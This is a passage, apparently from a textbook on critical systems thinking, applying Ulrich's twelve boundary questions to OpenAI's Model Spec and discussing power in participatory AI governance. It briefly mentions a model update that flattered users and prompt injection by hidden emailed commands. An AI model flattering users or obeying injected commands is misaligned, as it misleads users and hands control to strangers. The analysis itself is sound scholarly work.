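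Ulrich concludes that every claim about a system is partial in two senses. It rests on only some of the possible considerations, and it serves some people better than others. Nobody can avoid selecting considerations, but people can be open about their selection.

Expertise helps with only part of this. A statistician could measure the effects on landlords and tenants, and a lawyer could say how long the tenants were entitled to stay, but neither could determine from their training whether the tenants belong in the assessment. Ulrich and Reynolds want experts to work out the consequences of including or excluding the tenants, but they leave the choice to democratically legitimate decision-making. Ulrich criticises analysts who hide disputable boundary judgements behind "a façade of expertise".

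Ulrich built on Churchman's work. Churchman had wanted analysts to "sweep in" more and more of the world until they approached a view of the whole. Ulrich thought this was hopeless because any boundary, however wide, leaves something out. He also disliked the implication that the best systems thinker is whoever takes on the biggest problem.

Ulrich and Reynolds say CSH does not make every boundary as good as any other, because people can compare the consequences of different boundaries and ask each other to defend them. Their argument works best where a legislature or council can make the decision. CSH does not provide such a body, and for a private company's rules there may not be one.

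### The twelve questions

The questions fall into four groups, which cover where a plan's purpose comes from, who controls it, what knowledge it relies on and what makes it legitimate. Each group has one question about a role, one about what concerns people in that role, and one about the main difficulty in reconciling such concerns. The wording below adapts the versions in Ulrich and Reynolds and in Ulrich's *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics*.

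| Group | Role | Concern | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 1. Beneficiary: whose interests does the system serve? | 2. Purpose: what is it meant to bring about? | 3. Measure of improvement: how do people judge whether the results are an improvement? |
| Control | 4. Decision-maker: who can change the measure of improvement? | 5. Resources: which conditions of success does the decision-maker control? | 6. Decision environment: which conditions of success does the decision-maker not control? |
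| Knowledge | 7. Expert: who provides knowledge and experience? | 8. Expertise: what counts as relevant knowledge? | 9. Guarantor: what do people rely on as assurance of success? |
| Legitimacy | 10. Witness: who speaks for those affected but not involved? | 11. Emancipation: what chance do the affected have to free themselves from the assumptions of those involved? | 12. Worldview: whose idea of improvement prevails, and how do people reconcile it with others? |

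Questions 1 to 9 concern the involved, and 10 to 12 concern the affected. One person can have several of the roles.

People ask each question twice, once about what is the case and once about what ought to be. "Who is the decision-maker?" has a factual answer, but the answer to "Who ought to be the decision-maker?" depends on whose standpoint is taken, which the person answering should state. Where the two answers differ, someone may want to dispute the boundary.

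With an existing document, it is natural to start with the "is" answers, because the text supplies many of them. For groups, Ulrich and Reynolds suggest starting with the "ought" answers. Many people find it easier to start with their hopes, and everyone can then see which standard they are using to judge the present arrangements. Reynolds did this in the 1990s when he evaluated three rural planning projects in Botswana. He first wrote down his own ideal, in which the beneficiaries were the rural poor, future generations and non-human nature. In this ideal, the people who shared the communal land were both the decision-makers and, with help from scientists, the experts. He then mapped the actual projects. Readers who disagreed with his evaluation could see whether they were disputing his findings or his ideal.

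Question 6, in its "ought" form, is about what the decision-maker ought *not* to control. Ulrich and Reynolds want some conditions of success, including expertise, to remain independent, because people can't hold a decision-maker to account if the decision-maker controls everything they need to do so.

### Witnesses and guarantors

A witness speaks for those who are affected by a plan but have no part in it. Ulrich includes those who cannot speak for themselves, such as future generations and non-human nature. Anyone can claim to be a witness, so it also matters what basis they have for the claim. Amsterdam's Participation Council had a fairly strong basis for speaking about Smart Check because its members included welfare recipients. A developer's own user researcher would have a weaker one.

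Question 11 is separate because a witness who can speak only on the planners' terms is not enough. For example, the software firm could invite tenants to comment on the tone of its letters without letting them ask whether landlords should have such a tool at all.

A guarantor is whatever people rely on to assure them that a plan will succeed, such as agreement among experts, the involvement of stakeholders, long experience or political support. Ulrich and Reynolds call a guarantor false if the expertise behind it is incomplete or incompetent, or if people treat it as an authority that leaves no room for uncertainty or other points of view. In his ideal for Botswana, Reynolds warned against three kinds of false guarantor: "scientism", which is relying only on objective and statistical fact; "managerialism", relying only on helping people communicate; and "populism", relying only on the loudest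 collective voice.

All three have counterparts in AI development, where a team can trust benchmark scores, stakeholder workshops or user ratings too much. The user trials of the April 2025 GPT-4o update were a false guarantor. They showed only that people liked the answers, but OpenAI took this as assurance that the answers were good for them.

### The questions applied to OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that its models increasingly need to use judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

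The Spec also contains a chain of command, which determines whose instructions take priority. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them. Developers, the businesses that build applications on the model, direct those applications within the boundaries. Users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developers. Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

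The table below applies all twelve questions to the Spec. Most "is" answers describe the October 2026 version. Those marked "March" come from OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains how the company's staff write and test the Spec. The one marked "2025" comes from the October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). The "ought" answers are invented and give the views of the firm that sells letters to landlords and of the tenants' adviser.

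| Question | Is | Ought, for the software firm | Ought, for the tenants' adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Beneficiary | Users and developers first, with protection for others; benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, but not one for the model to pursue by itself (March) | The firm and its landlords | Everyone a letter affects, including tenants |
| 2. Purpose | To help people pursue what matters to them, within safety limits | To carry out lawful requests well | To help landlords without misleading tenants |
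| 3. Measure of improvement | Whether people can understand, apply and revise the Spec, and how closely models follow it (March) | Fewer refusals, and no surprises when the model changes | Fewer tenants leaving because they don't know their rights |
| 4. Decision-maker | OpenAI, where staff from many departments approve changes (March) | OpenAI for safety limits, developers for the rest | A body on which affected groups have votes |
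| 5. Resources | The Spec's wording, the training and OpenAI's own instructions to the model | Training and safety limits, but not developers' settings | Training and wording, but not the handling of complaints |
| 6. Decision environment | Laws, competitors, and what developers and users choose to do | Developers' freedom to change supplier | Independent auditors and a complaints body that OpenAI cannot overrule |
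| 7. Expert | Staff in research, engineering, safety, policy, law and other fields (March) | The same staff, with developers who know their trade | Housing advisers, and tenants who have received such letters |
| 8. Expertise | Knowledge of models, safety and law, with feedback from use and surveys | What customers want and the law permits | What happens to people after a letter arrives |
| 9. Guarantor | Internal review, compliance tests and public feedback (March); competition to discourage developers from restricting users too much (2025) | Contracts and competition | Independent checks on outcomes |
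| 10. Witness | The model, which should attend to the circumstances of those affected | Courts and housing regulators | Tenants' organisations with a right to object |
| 11. Emancipation | Safety limits that users cannot remove, and the chance to criticise a public document | Tenants can ignore a letter or take advice | Tenants can find out that a model wrote the letter and challenge the rule behind it |
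| 12. Worldview | People should direct AI within limits that OpenAI sets; OpenAI decides how to respond to other views | Users are responsible for their own lawful requests | A tool's makers share responsibility for effects they could foresee |

The tenth row is the most surprising because the tenant's nearest witness is a model that takes instructions from the landlord, which would be a conflict of interest for a lawyer. The model has this role because, under the value of care, it should also take account of the tenant.

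The tenant also cannot instruct the model. In the 2025 version, quoted text and tool outputs have no authority unless someone higher in the chain of command grants it. This rule is good for security, because without it a stranger could take over someone's assistant by emailing it hidden commands. But it also means that if a landlord pastes in the tenant's reply, the model treats it only as material for the next letter.

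OpenAI has a serious defence of this arrangement. It wrote in March that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The new Spec likewise warns that a model which privately decides what future society should choose would undermine human agency. Giving the model a stronger duty to outsiders would give it, and the company that trains it, more power over users.

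The adviser could accept this argument and still ask for most of what the last column lists. Votes for affected groups, independent audits and a right to object would change how people write and check the rules, without having the model overrule a landlord mid-conversation. These measures would also be slow and expensive, and someone would have to choose among the many groups that a general-purpose model affects. The firm could add that tenants already have courts and housing law, which a technology company should not duplicate. The table doesn't show who is right, but the two sides can now see that they disagree about who should write and check the rules, and that better letters would not settle this.

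### What a compliance check would miss

In March 2026 OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's assertions as possible with a small number of examples. Such tests help find models that break their developer's rules, but they cannot reveal an omission from the rules, because the rules are the standard the model is tested against.

In a hypothetical test of 100 of the landlord letters, 96 are accurate, lawful and faithful to what the landlord asked for, so compliance is 96%. Thirty of those 96 do not mention the tenant's right to stay, but compliance remains 96% if no rule in the test requires them to. If OpenAI added such a rule, the figure would fall to 66% although the model had not changed. The adviser would want the rule and the firm would not, and more testing could not settle their disagreement.

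A change to the rules can also affect people outside the conversation. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects" from root level, which nobody can override in a conversation, to user level, where an explicit instruction from the user can override it. According to Claude Opus, an Anthropic model that Mowshowitz consulted, the change made no practical difference, given what users could already do. That may be right, and the Spec's firm limits on harm still apply. But while a compliance test would only check behavior against the new rule, someone using question 4 would ask why the user alone can waive a protection that also benefits other people.

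OpenAI's three criteria for the success of the Spec have a similar limitation, because a set of rules could meet all three and still serve tenants badly. OpenAI wants the Spec to be legible, so that people can form accurate expectations of a model; actionable, so that staff can use it to design tests and diagnose incidents; and revisable.

The same company also writes the rules, trains the models, designs the official tests and decides when to revise the rules. Publishing the rules is a partial check on this. OpenAI wants people outside the company to be able to tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature", and without a public document many of the "is" answers above would be guesses. Outsiders can criticise but cannot change the measure of improvement, so by Ulrich's definition they are not decision-makers.

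### Public input to the rules

Besides inviting comments from the public, OpenAI reported in February 2025 that it had run pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, describes a survey of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant considered between 5 and 20 prompts for which the best response was a matter of opinion, ranked four possible answers to each one and explained the choices.

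The participants did not review the Spec itself. OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest.

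The 80% figure is hard to interpret. If it counts pairs of answers, as OpenAI's discussion of "pairwise preferences" suggests, random rankings would agree about half the time. An average can also hide a minority who agree with the model much less often. The average would be 80% if everyone agreed with the model 80% of the time, but also if 900 people agreed 84% of the time and the other 100 only 44%. OpenAI acknowledged that disagreement within the group was important and left it for later research.

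It acknowledged other weaknesses. Participants had to read English. They gave their preferences on specific prompts, without necessarily considering wider effects such as mass political persuasion, and OpenAI did not go back to ask them whether the proposed changes matched what they had meant. It also recognised that a process with many automated parts might not be legitimate enough.

The questions bring out two further limits. OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the chain of command, so the public had the least influence over the rules that limit everyone else. Participants also judged how a model should answer the person asking, but none took part as someone the answer was about, such as a tenant. A larger sample would not change this unless OpenAI also asked people a different question.

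*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI invited the public to say where they disagree with the balance it struck in the October 2026 version. The invitation covers the whole document, but OpenAI made it after writing the document, and it reaches mainly people who already follow such announcements.

Anthropic publishes a comparable document, a constitution for its model Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October update widened the difference. But the two documents are similar on questions 4 and 10. Anthropic's staff write and approve the constitution. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude is meant to act on behalf of Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users, while caring about other people's interests without taking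 their instructions. A tenant would be in much the same position with either model. In a 2023 experiment, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles, then trained a research model on the result. Those participants could at least suggest rules that nobody at the company had thought of.

### Groups caught between two boundaries

The Spec only partly includes the tenants. Midgley described this position in *The Sacred and Profane in Critical Systems Thinking* (1992). He imagined two groups looking at the same situation. One draws a narrow boundary around what it thinks is relevant, and the other draws a wider one. Whatever lies between the two boundaries is marginal. Each boundary goes with its own ethics, so the groups disagree about what they owe to the people in the margin.

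Midgley argued that such a conflict often settles when the marginal people or things acquire a special status. If others come to see them as "profane", or less deserving of respect, ignoring them seems reasonable and the narrow boundary prevails. If others come to see them as "sacred", the wider boundary gains support. Rituals, by which Midgley meant repeated practices that express the status, then help keep it in place.

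The users who protested the loss of GPT-4o fit this account fairly well. The product team drew a narrow boundary around people who were content with the newest model, while a wider one would also have included those who had built work or a routine around the old model. Critics who attributed the protest to attachment made this group seem slightly disreputable. Some protesters did the reverse and treated the model itself as irreplaceable.

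For the Spec, the narrow boundary includes OpenAI, developers and users, and the wide one includes everyone a model's work affects. Mowshowitz's summary of the new list of risks begins with manipulation by third parties. Engineers have good reason to worry about this, but a team that usually encounters outsiders as possible attackers may find it harder to think of them as people it owes something to. An investigator could test this conjecture by asking staff for examples of third parties and counting how many are victims.

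Midgley's account suggests checks that the twelve questions leave implicit. An investigator can sketch both boundaries, list who falls between them, and note what people call that group. Terms such as "edge cases", "bad actors" and "power users" are worth following up. It also helps to find the routine that maintains the group's status, such as a dashboard that counts only active users.

### A proposed third boundary

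Goede and Goede (2025) think the method needs another extension, which they present in *Introducing Critical Systems Heuristics 2.0*. They read CSH as already examining two boundaries, one between the resources a decision-maker controls and the surrounding environment, and one between the involved and the affected. They propose a third, which covers the possible causal structures in an organisation and the feedback loops among them.

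Goede and Goede start with badly designed information systems that force employees to find workarounds to do their jobs. The workarounds then undermine the rules that the systems were supposed to enforce. Goede and Goede draw on critical realism, the philosophy that underlying structures produce events whether or not anyone observes those structures. They want users of CSH to look for such structures to understand unintended consequences, particularly for people who had no part in the planning.

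The landlord letters show what this could add. If OpenAI made the model insist on mentioning tenants' rights, some landlords might delete the sentence, and others might switch tools. The rule would then protect fewer tenants than OpenAI expected. A second loop runs through training. Landlords can rate the letters but tenants can't, so if the developer trains on those ratings, the model will learn to please landlords, and each new version may neglect tenants a little more without anyone having decided to leave them out.

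An investigator could reach some of this through questions 6 and 8, by asking what the decision-maker doesn't control and which knowledge is missing. A separate boundary has the advantage of making people trace what happens after the first effect. But the proposal is conceptual and grew out of one kind of problem, so it is too early to say whether inquiries that use it find more. It also adds work to a method that some people already find demanding.

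### When the questions become a form

A team could fill in a table like the one above in an afternoon without speaking to anyone, and it would look complete. Ulrich warns against treating the method as a step-by-step technique for finding the right boundaries. Ulrich and Reynolds say people often mistake its purpose for fixing the answers, which would put the boundaries beyond further discussion. A company that did this would have a document showing that it had considered the affected, and could use it as a false guarantor.

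The signs are usually visible in the table itself. One is that every "ought" answer matches its "is" answer, since Ulrich finds that the two usually differ. Another is that the witness is one of the developer's own departments. Two more are that the same person wrote every column and that the table is dated after the decision it is supposed to inform. The worked example fails on authorship, because no landlord, developer or tenant has corrected the views it attributes to them.

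Difficult wording makes form-filling more likely. A commenter on Ulrich's article, who had studied CSH for a master's project, reported that interviewees liked the idea behind the questions but found them wordy and too hard to use for people who need to question experts. Ulrich replied that each question is as long as it needs to be, and that most people can use short versions once they understand the intention.

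A team can reduce the danger by having people from affected groups write their "ought" answers before they see anyone else's, and by leaving a cell blank if nobody knows the answer. Ulrich and Reynolds also allow people to begin with whichever question seems most pressing. Tenants would probably begin with question 10 and ask who spoke for them when OpenAI wrote the rule.

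## When one party controls the outcome

A tenant can ask who represented them when OpenAI wrote a rule, but OpenAI does not have to answer, and it could keep the rule even if it answered fully and honestly. Critics of soft systems methodology (SSM) had raised this problem of unequal power by the early 1980s, mostly with managers and workers in mind.

### The argument that soft methods favour the strong

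The criticism has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People using SSM decide what to change through debate, so the outcome can be no fairer than the debate.
2. A debate between unequals favours the stronger party, because the others depend on it and watch what they say.
3. An accommodation needs the stronger party's consent, and that party will seldom agree to give up much.
4. The agreements people reach through SSM therefore tend to preserve existing arrangements.

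*The nature of soft systems thinking* (Jackson, 1982) criticized the work of Churchman, Checkland and Russell Ackoff, an American planning theorist. *Accommodation and critique* (Smith and Midgley, 2024) reports that Jackson and other early critics thought soft methods took too much for granted about people's willingness and ability to talk freely. Jackson was thinking of social class as well as rank at work, and argued in 1985 that privilege and coercion can shape a discussion in ways that are hard to detect.

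Mingers's 1984 version concentrated on theory. He thought Checkland's view of social reality, as something people continually construct through their interpretations, was too subjective. A debate may change how employees see their jobs without changing who can dismiss them. Mingers and Jackson both complained that SSM had no theory of emancipation, or how people free themselves from such constraints. Without one, an investigator has little basis for telling whether people accepted a compromise willingly or because they had no choice.

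The premise about debate, if anything, overstates what SSM offers, because the method does not guarantee a debate. Jeremy Rose, in *Soft Systems Methodology as a Social Science Research Tool*, notes that a chief executive could carry out the whole inquiry alone "in her back bedroom" and impose the result. He adds that successful inquiries are usually participative, since people seldom feel they own a solution they had no part in. A sponsor therefore has a practical reason to involve the people whose cooperation it needs. For OpenAI, these include the engineers who would carry out a change in the rules, but not the tenant.

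The stronger party's advantage is hard to see when other people stay silent. Fuenmayor, a Venezuelan systems theorist, argued that investigators cannot assume communication is open just because nobody complains of coercion. Midgley's doctoral thesis, *Unity and pluralism*, uses "coercive" for situations in which power hides a disagreement or stops it from surfacing. Soft methods work by exploring differences between viewpoints, so if people keep their differences to themselves, the investigator ends up supporting the dominant view.

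An invented negotiation shows why consent matters so much. A developer gives two weeks' notice before it retires a model, and users ask for 26. Eight weeks would cost the developer $3 million and 26 weeks would cost $12 million, while any agreement would earn it goodwill worth $4 million. Compared with no agreement, eight weeks leaves the developer $1 million better off and 26 weeks $8 million worse off, so it will accept eight weeks and refuse 26. If failed talks would lose it a customer worth $9 million, it would still prefer eight weeks, but 26 would now be better than no agreement. The users' arguments are the same in both cases, and only the developer's cost of walking away has changed.

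The example also shows the criticism's weakest point, which is that it treats the developer's valuations as fixed, whereas Checkland hoped that debate would change what people value. Managers who came to care about the users' losses might accept 26 weeks without any threat. The argument supports a tendency, but the critics gave no figures for how often it holds.

### Checkland's reply

Checkland published a short reply to Jackson in the same journal volume. He answered more fully in his thirty-year retrospective, which distinguishes a methodology, a set of principles, from the method a user makes from it for a particular situation. In his view, calling SSM "conservative" or "emancipatory" confuses the two, because the method can be either, depending on who uses it and where. An observer can judge the principles only together with the user and the situation.

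He had some evidence that people used SSM in different ways. Atkinson examined three completed SSM studies in detail and found that one was openly committed to making cooperatives more effective, while another treated SSM as expertise that the consultant need not share with clients. In 1992 Mingers conceded that SSM's advocates had mostly served managers and looked at organisations from the inside, but he thought they could equally well model an organisation's relations with the power structures of society.

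Checkland's reply refutes the claim that SSM must be conservative. It is weaker against the claim that SSM usually is, because most inquiries have a paying client, who is usually in charge of something. And if nobody can blame the methodology for a bad result, its supporters can't credit it with a good one either. Checkland accepts this when he warns readers never to imagine that a methodology can itself lead to improvement.

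SSM's analysis of power partly addresses the problem. For some years, Checkland's group studied the politics of a situation only informally. In 1988, after the critics had written, Checkland published a version of SSM that included cultural and political analysis alongside the models. Frank Stowell then developed the idea of "commodities" of power in a light engineering company and an educational publisher. He wanted to help people discuss power, which normally comes up only indirectly, in office jokes. An investigator who has done this analysis is less likely to mistake a manager's preference for a shared view.

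But Checkland admits that in many situations people lack the confidence to discuss power openly, so the analysis is hardest to do where it matters most. It may even strengthen the tendency Jackson described. Investigators using SSM look for changes that are culturally feasible, and one who understands accurately who holds power can predict which proposals those people will refuse and drop them before anyone has argued for them. One safeguard is to list the proposals the team drops as unfeasible and name the person whose objection the team expected to each.

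### What a lay critic can do with boundary questions

Ulrich designed critical systems heuristics (CSH) for people on the weaker side of such a debate. Gregory (1992) explains in *Critical systems thinking and pluralism* that Ulrich wanted everyone a design is likely to affect to join the designers in deciding on it. He also had to explain how people without technical training could argue effectively with the designers.

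His answer works because expertise cannot settle a boundary judgement. Suppose an engineer calls the landlord letters a success. A tenant who knows nothing about machine learning can ask whether the letters would still be a success if tenants counted too. The tenant only has to show that the engineer's conclusion depends on a choice that engineering cannot justify, not that the wider boundary is correct. The engineer is also a layperson on that choice, and has to defend it as a value judgement or withdraw the claim. Ulrich calls this the polemical use of boundary judgements.

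The argument is sound within limits, and it requires less of participants than most technical consultations do. Even when everyone participates willingly, the tenant needs to know that the letters exist and that someone has called them a success. An expert can also answer with so much detail that it hides the boundary again, in which case the tenant should repeat the question.

The more serious objection is that nothing in CSH obliges the engineer to take part. Exposing an assumption embarrasses someone who has publicly promised to be impartial, or who has to satisfy a judge, a regulator or a voter. Someone with no such obligation can say "yes, we counted only our customers" and carry on. The questions help people make a case, but they still need a forum that will hear it.

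The people affected may also see nothing wrong with existing arrangements, and critical systems thinkers tried to allow for cases where they are mistaken. Jackson identified the need for a method to deal with such cases in 1987, and *Unity and pluralism* reports that the field had made no progress on one four years later. It is dangerous to decide that other people are mistaken about their own satisfaction. A safety researcher might say this about users who were attached to GPT-4o, and those users might say it about people who are content with whichever model the company gives them. An investigator can offer either group information it lacks, but should not count its contentment as a hidden objection.

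The school that took up these concerns also found it hard to stay independent of its clients. In *The road to emancipation*, Tsoukas (1993) complained that critical theory had become secondary to techniques for changing organisations, with only occasional pronouncements about human well-being and emancipation.

### Critique or accommodation

Fuenmayor's group at the Universidad de Los Andes argued that if an accommodation is a modest step that most people can live with, it must leave the existing order in place. So they rejected accommodation and practised continual critique instead. In one study, they compared several interpretations of Venezuela's universities and preferred the view that universities absorb people who might otherwise become revolutionaries.

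Jackson, who had been an early critic of SSM, defended accommodation in a 1992 reply. He argued that where people disagree, accommodation is the only way to act together without coercion, so those who refuse it cannot act at all. Robert Flood added that the people the group studied had no voice in its analyses and might freely accept arrangements that a detached critic dislikes. One member of the group later responded to this criticism by working with residents' associations for many years.

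Smith and Midgley think that each side recognizes only one of two risks. Critics who work alone may lose the people whose cooperation any change requires, while investigators who put agreement first may have to satisfy the most conservative party and so change very little. Smith and Midgley illustrate each risk with a case.

The first case concerned a proposed dam to store water for irrigation. Farmers and the local council wanted the dam to protect farm businesses and jobs. The investigators also brought in people who cared about biodiversity, fishing, kayaking and birdwatching, and the enlarged group agreed on a broader water strategy that still included a dam. The council later consulted the public on this strategy and another it had developed without participation, and all the objections were to the latter.

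In the second case, investigators used the twelve CSH questions and one of Ackoff's planning methods to discuss how the United States should govern the use of antibiotics and similar drugs in farming. Beef farmers, dairy farmers, public health professionals and consumer advocates distrusted one another, so the investigators met each group separately. They planned to bring the groups together later and to involve industry bodies and the Department of Agriculture, but the covid-19 pandemic prevented this. The investigators wrote a detailed report of their own, but nobody had acted on it when Smith and Midgley described the case.

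Neither case proves the argument. Smith and Midgley are sure that a dam plan made only with farmers and the council would have met conflict. Their claim is plausible but rests on one comparison. The pandemic interrupted the work in the second case, so it can't show how much the emphasis on critique contributed. The council in the first case also had to consult the public, while an AI company usually doesn't have to.

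Midgley and his co-author take their answer from the British philosopher Gillian Rose, who used the phrase "broken middle" for the space between two ideas that depend on each other but never fully merge. Her main example is law and ethics. People who think the law is already perfectly ethical stop noticing the injustices it causes, while those who reject it because it is imperfect lose its protection. The task is to improve the law while knowing that it will always fall short, and Rose called the aim "a good enough justice".

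An accommodation settles an argument for long enough that people can act, and critique reopens it when the accommodation turns out to have excluded someone. An inquiry could do this by giving every accommodation an expiry date and listing the people it left out. For example, the parties might accept eight weeks' notice for the next two model retirements, then review the notice period with users who had missed the deadline.

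This is better advice than choosing one side, but Rose's idea gives a group no way to decide when to stop arguing and gives the weaker party no extra power. Her view of power is more useful here. She worried that people who see every institution as oppressive can no longer distinguish a court or scientific body that might help them from the government or company they need help against. A law that forces a developer to disclose an accident is also an exercise of power, and one that the people affected have reason to want.

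### An inquiry paid for by a developer

Suppose an AI developer hires a team to investigate how it retires models. According to Dwivedi and Midgley in *Festschrift for Mike Jackson*, Jackson argued in 1988 that practitioners should examine a client's remit with the stakeholders, taking account of power, before choosing a method. The team would therefore negotiate the contract before drawing a rich picture.

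| Question | Arrangement that leaves the sponsor in control | Arrangement that gives others some control |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses participants? | The developer invites users it already knows | Outside groups nominate some participants, and the team recruits people who have left the service |
| Who can veto a proposal? | Any senior manager, privately | One named executive, in writing and with reasons that participants can read |
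| Who sees the findings? | The developer, which decides what to publish | Participants and the developer at the same time, with a fixed publication date |
| Who can end the inquiry? | The developer, without explanation | Either side, with a public statement of why |

A company has legitimate reasons to limit some of this. It may need to remove security details or personal data from a report, and a contract can allow that while preventing it from removing criticism. It may also keep the final decision, since its directors are responsible for the business, but participants can accept a veto more easily if they know about it beforehand. The developer should pay participants for their time through an intermediary, and should not make continued access to a model depend on what they say.

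Outside leverage makes the result harder to ignore, as the lost customer did in the invented negotiation. Some of this leverage comes from new state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. From January 2027, New York will require such reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

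These laws would help an inquiry into a severe safety failure, because the team could request records the developer must already keep and compare them with what staff say. They are unlikely to help a novelist whose preferred model has disappeared or a tenant who received a misleading letter. In those cases, pressure on the developer has to come from consumer law, large customers, its own staff or publicity. Publicity is unreliable, as the users who protested for GPT-4o found.

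### Could participation change the decision?

Before the first meeting, the team can test whether the inquiry could affect the decision. It asks the responsible executive to write down what the decision is, when they will make it, which options are still open, and what finding would change their choice. If the executive cannot name such a finding, the inquiry may still inform people, but it shouldn't be called participation.

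The executive also writes down what the company would do if there were no inquiry, and gives this plan, sealed, to someone independent. Afterwards the team compares the plan with what the company did. In an invented case, participants make 12 recommendations and the company announces that it has adopted nine, or 75%. The plan already contained eight of those nine. The company adopted only one of the four recommendations that were new to it, so the relevant figure is 25%.

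The comparison is more informative than a count of adopted suggestions. Amsterdam's Participation Council would have done well on such a count, although it had no say in whether to build the model. However, a company could cheat on the comparison by leaving things out of its plan, and one new recommendation may matter more than eight old ones.

A practitioner should refuse the work if:

- the company has already made the decision and will not tell participants so;
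- the company alone chooses who takes part, and the people most affected are missing;
- the company can suppress the findings or rewrite the conclusions;
- participants could lose their jobs, accounts or legal claims by speaking, and nobody can protect them.

Some of these problems appear only after the work has started. If the company makes the decision halfway through, drops a critic from the group, or cites people's attendance as evidence that they support the result, the team should stop and tell participants why. The contract should guarantee payment for work done up to that point, so that the team doesn't carry on to avoid losing its fee.

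Refusing can harm other people too. A flawed inquiry may be the only time a developer hears from the people it has harmed, and the next consultant it chooses may ask fewer questions. A practitioner can offer a smaller job under an accurate name, such as a set of interviews about a decision already made, but shouldn't describe the interviews as a negotiation. The practitioner can also work for the affected group instead and help it prepare questions for a regulator or a journalist.

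### A workshop and a billion users

Even a well-run inquiry with an honest sponsor involves perhaps 40 people, while a popular model may have a billion users. A workshop of that size is a poor way to measure opinion. If the organisers chose 40 people at random and half of them supported a rule, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points. With 1,000 people it would be about three points, and the total number of users makes almost no difference to either figure.

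Small groups of users are a greater problem. Suppose a rule harms one user in a thousand, which is a million people out of a billion. A workshop of 40 randomly chosen users has only a 4% chance of including any of them, and a random sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance. Organisers can recruit such people, and usually should, but then they can't use the workshop to estimate how common any view is. Neither approach includes the tenant if the organisers recruit only users.

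Better sampling would not give the participants authority over everyone else. A survey can show what people would probably say, but those who were not surveyed have not authorized the respondents to decide for them and cannot remove them if they decide badly. A legislature has that authority, however imperfectly, as do some elected councils and regulators acting under a statute. A company that writes "users chose this rule" after a workshop claims a mandate that no user gave it.

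Workshop participants can identify harms that nobody had listed, clarify what a disagreement is about and draft rules that opposing parties could tolerate. A larger survey can then test how widely people accept the draft, with separate results for the groups it would burden. The company or a public body must still make the decision under its own name, and people who had no part in the process need a way to challenge it. Where the rule affects basic rights or large numbers of people who do not use the product, a public body should decide, and a developer's inquiry can only supply evidence.

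## Choosing an intervention and combining methods

People deciding how to respond to an alignment failure usually have to act before they know everything they would like to. More research helps only if they are missing facts. The strategic choice approach, which John Friend and Allen Hickling developed from studies of planning in the 1960s and 1970s, helps a group work out what kind of uncertainty is delaying its decision and what to do next.

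### Investigate, consult or coordinate

*The Strategic Adviser* (Friend, 2002), the manual for a program that supports the approach, describes three requests that people tend to make when facing a difficult decision. Some ask for more research, some ask for clearer guidance on which aims matter most, and some think the decision is too narrowly defined and want to involve people making related decisions. Friend treats each request as a response to a different kind of uncertainty.

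| Uncertainty about | Example from the GPT-4o case | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Which change in the April 2025 update made the model flatter people? | Investigate, by retraining the model with one change removed at a time |
| Values | How much warmth should users give up for more candid advice? | Consult the people affected, then have someone with authority set a policy |
| Other people's decisions | Will the staff who allocate computing capacity keep older models running? | Coordinate, by negotiating or planning jointly with them |

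Hobbs (2023), in *The Strategic Choice Approach in shaping public policies*, describes the response to uncertain values as political. Another survey would only confirm that people disagree. Finding out whether a training signal caused the flattery would take an experiment rather than a workshop.

Some questions combine all three kinds of uncertainty. For example, whether two weeks is enough notice before a model is retired depends on how long users need to move their work, how much their inconvenience matters, and when another team will release the replacement. The group has to separate these parts before it can choose a next step for each.

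Friend advises groups to concentrate on the uncertainties that matter most to their current decision, which often means gathering less information than they had planned. A group can leave a question open if no plausible answer would change what it does.

A strategic choice workshop typically involves 6 to 15 people and lasts from half a day to two days. Participants move back and forth among four activities: shaping the problem, designing possible schemes, comparing them, and choosing what to do. To design the schemes, they list the options for each decision and combine them. Suppose OpenAI must decide whether to retrain a model, whether to add a release test, and how much notice to give users (none, two weeks or eight weeks). There are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 possible schemes. If the company lacks the computing capacity to retrain one model while running another for eight weeks, the group strikes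 out the two schemes that combine retraining with eight weeks' notice, leaving ten.

### From agreed losses to hazards

Tracing a harm through a complicated organisation takes a different kind of method. Safety engineers use System Theoretic Process Analysis, which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed to find accidents that arise from interactions among people, software and equipment, even when no single part has broken. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted it for AI in a guideline called PHASE, short for Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems. It has four steps:

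1. List the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the parts of the system that someone can control.
2. Draw a control diagram, which shows who or what directs each process and what feedback comes back.
3. For each control action, identify the circumstances in which it would be unsafe.
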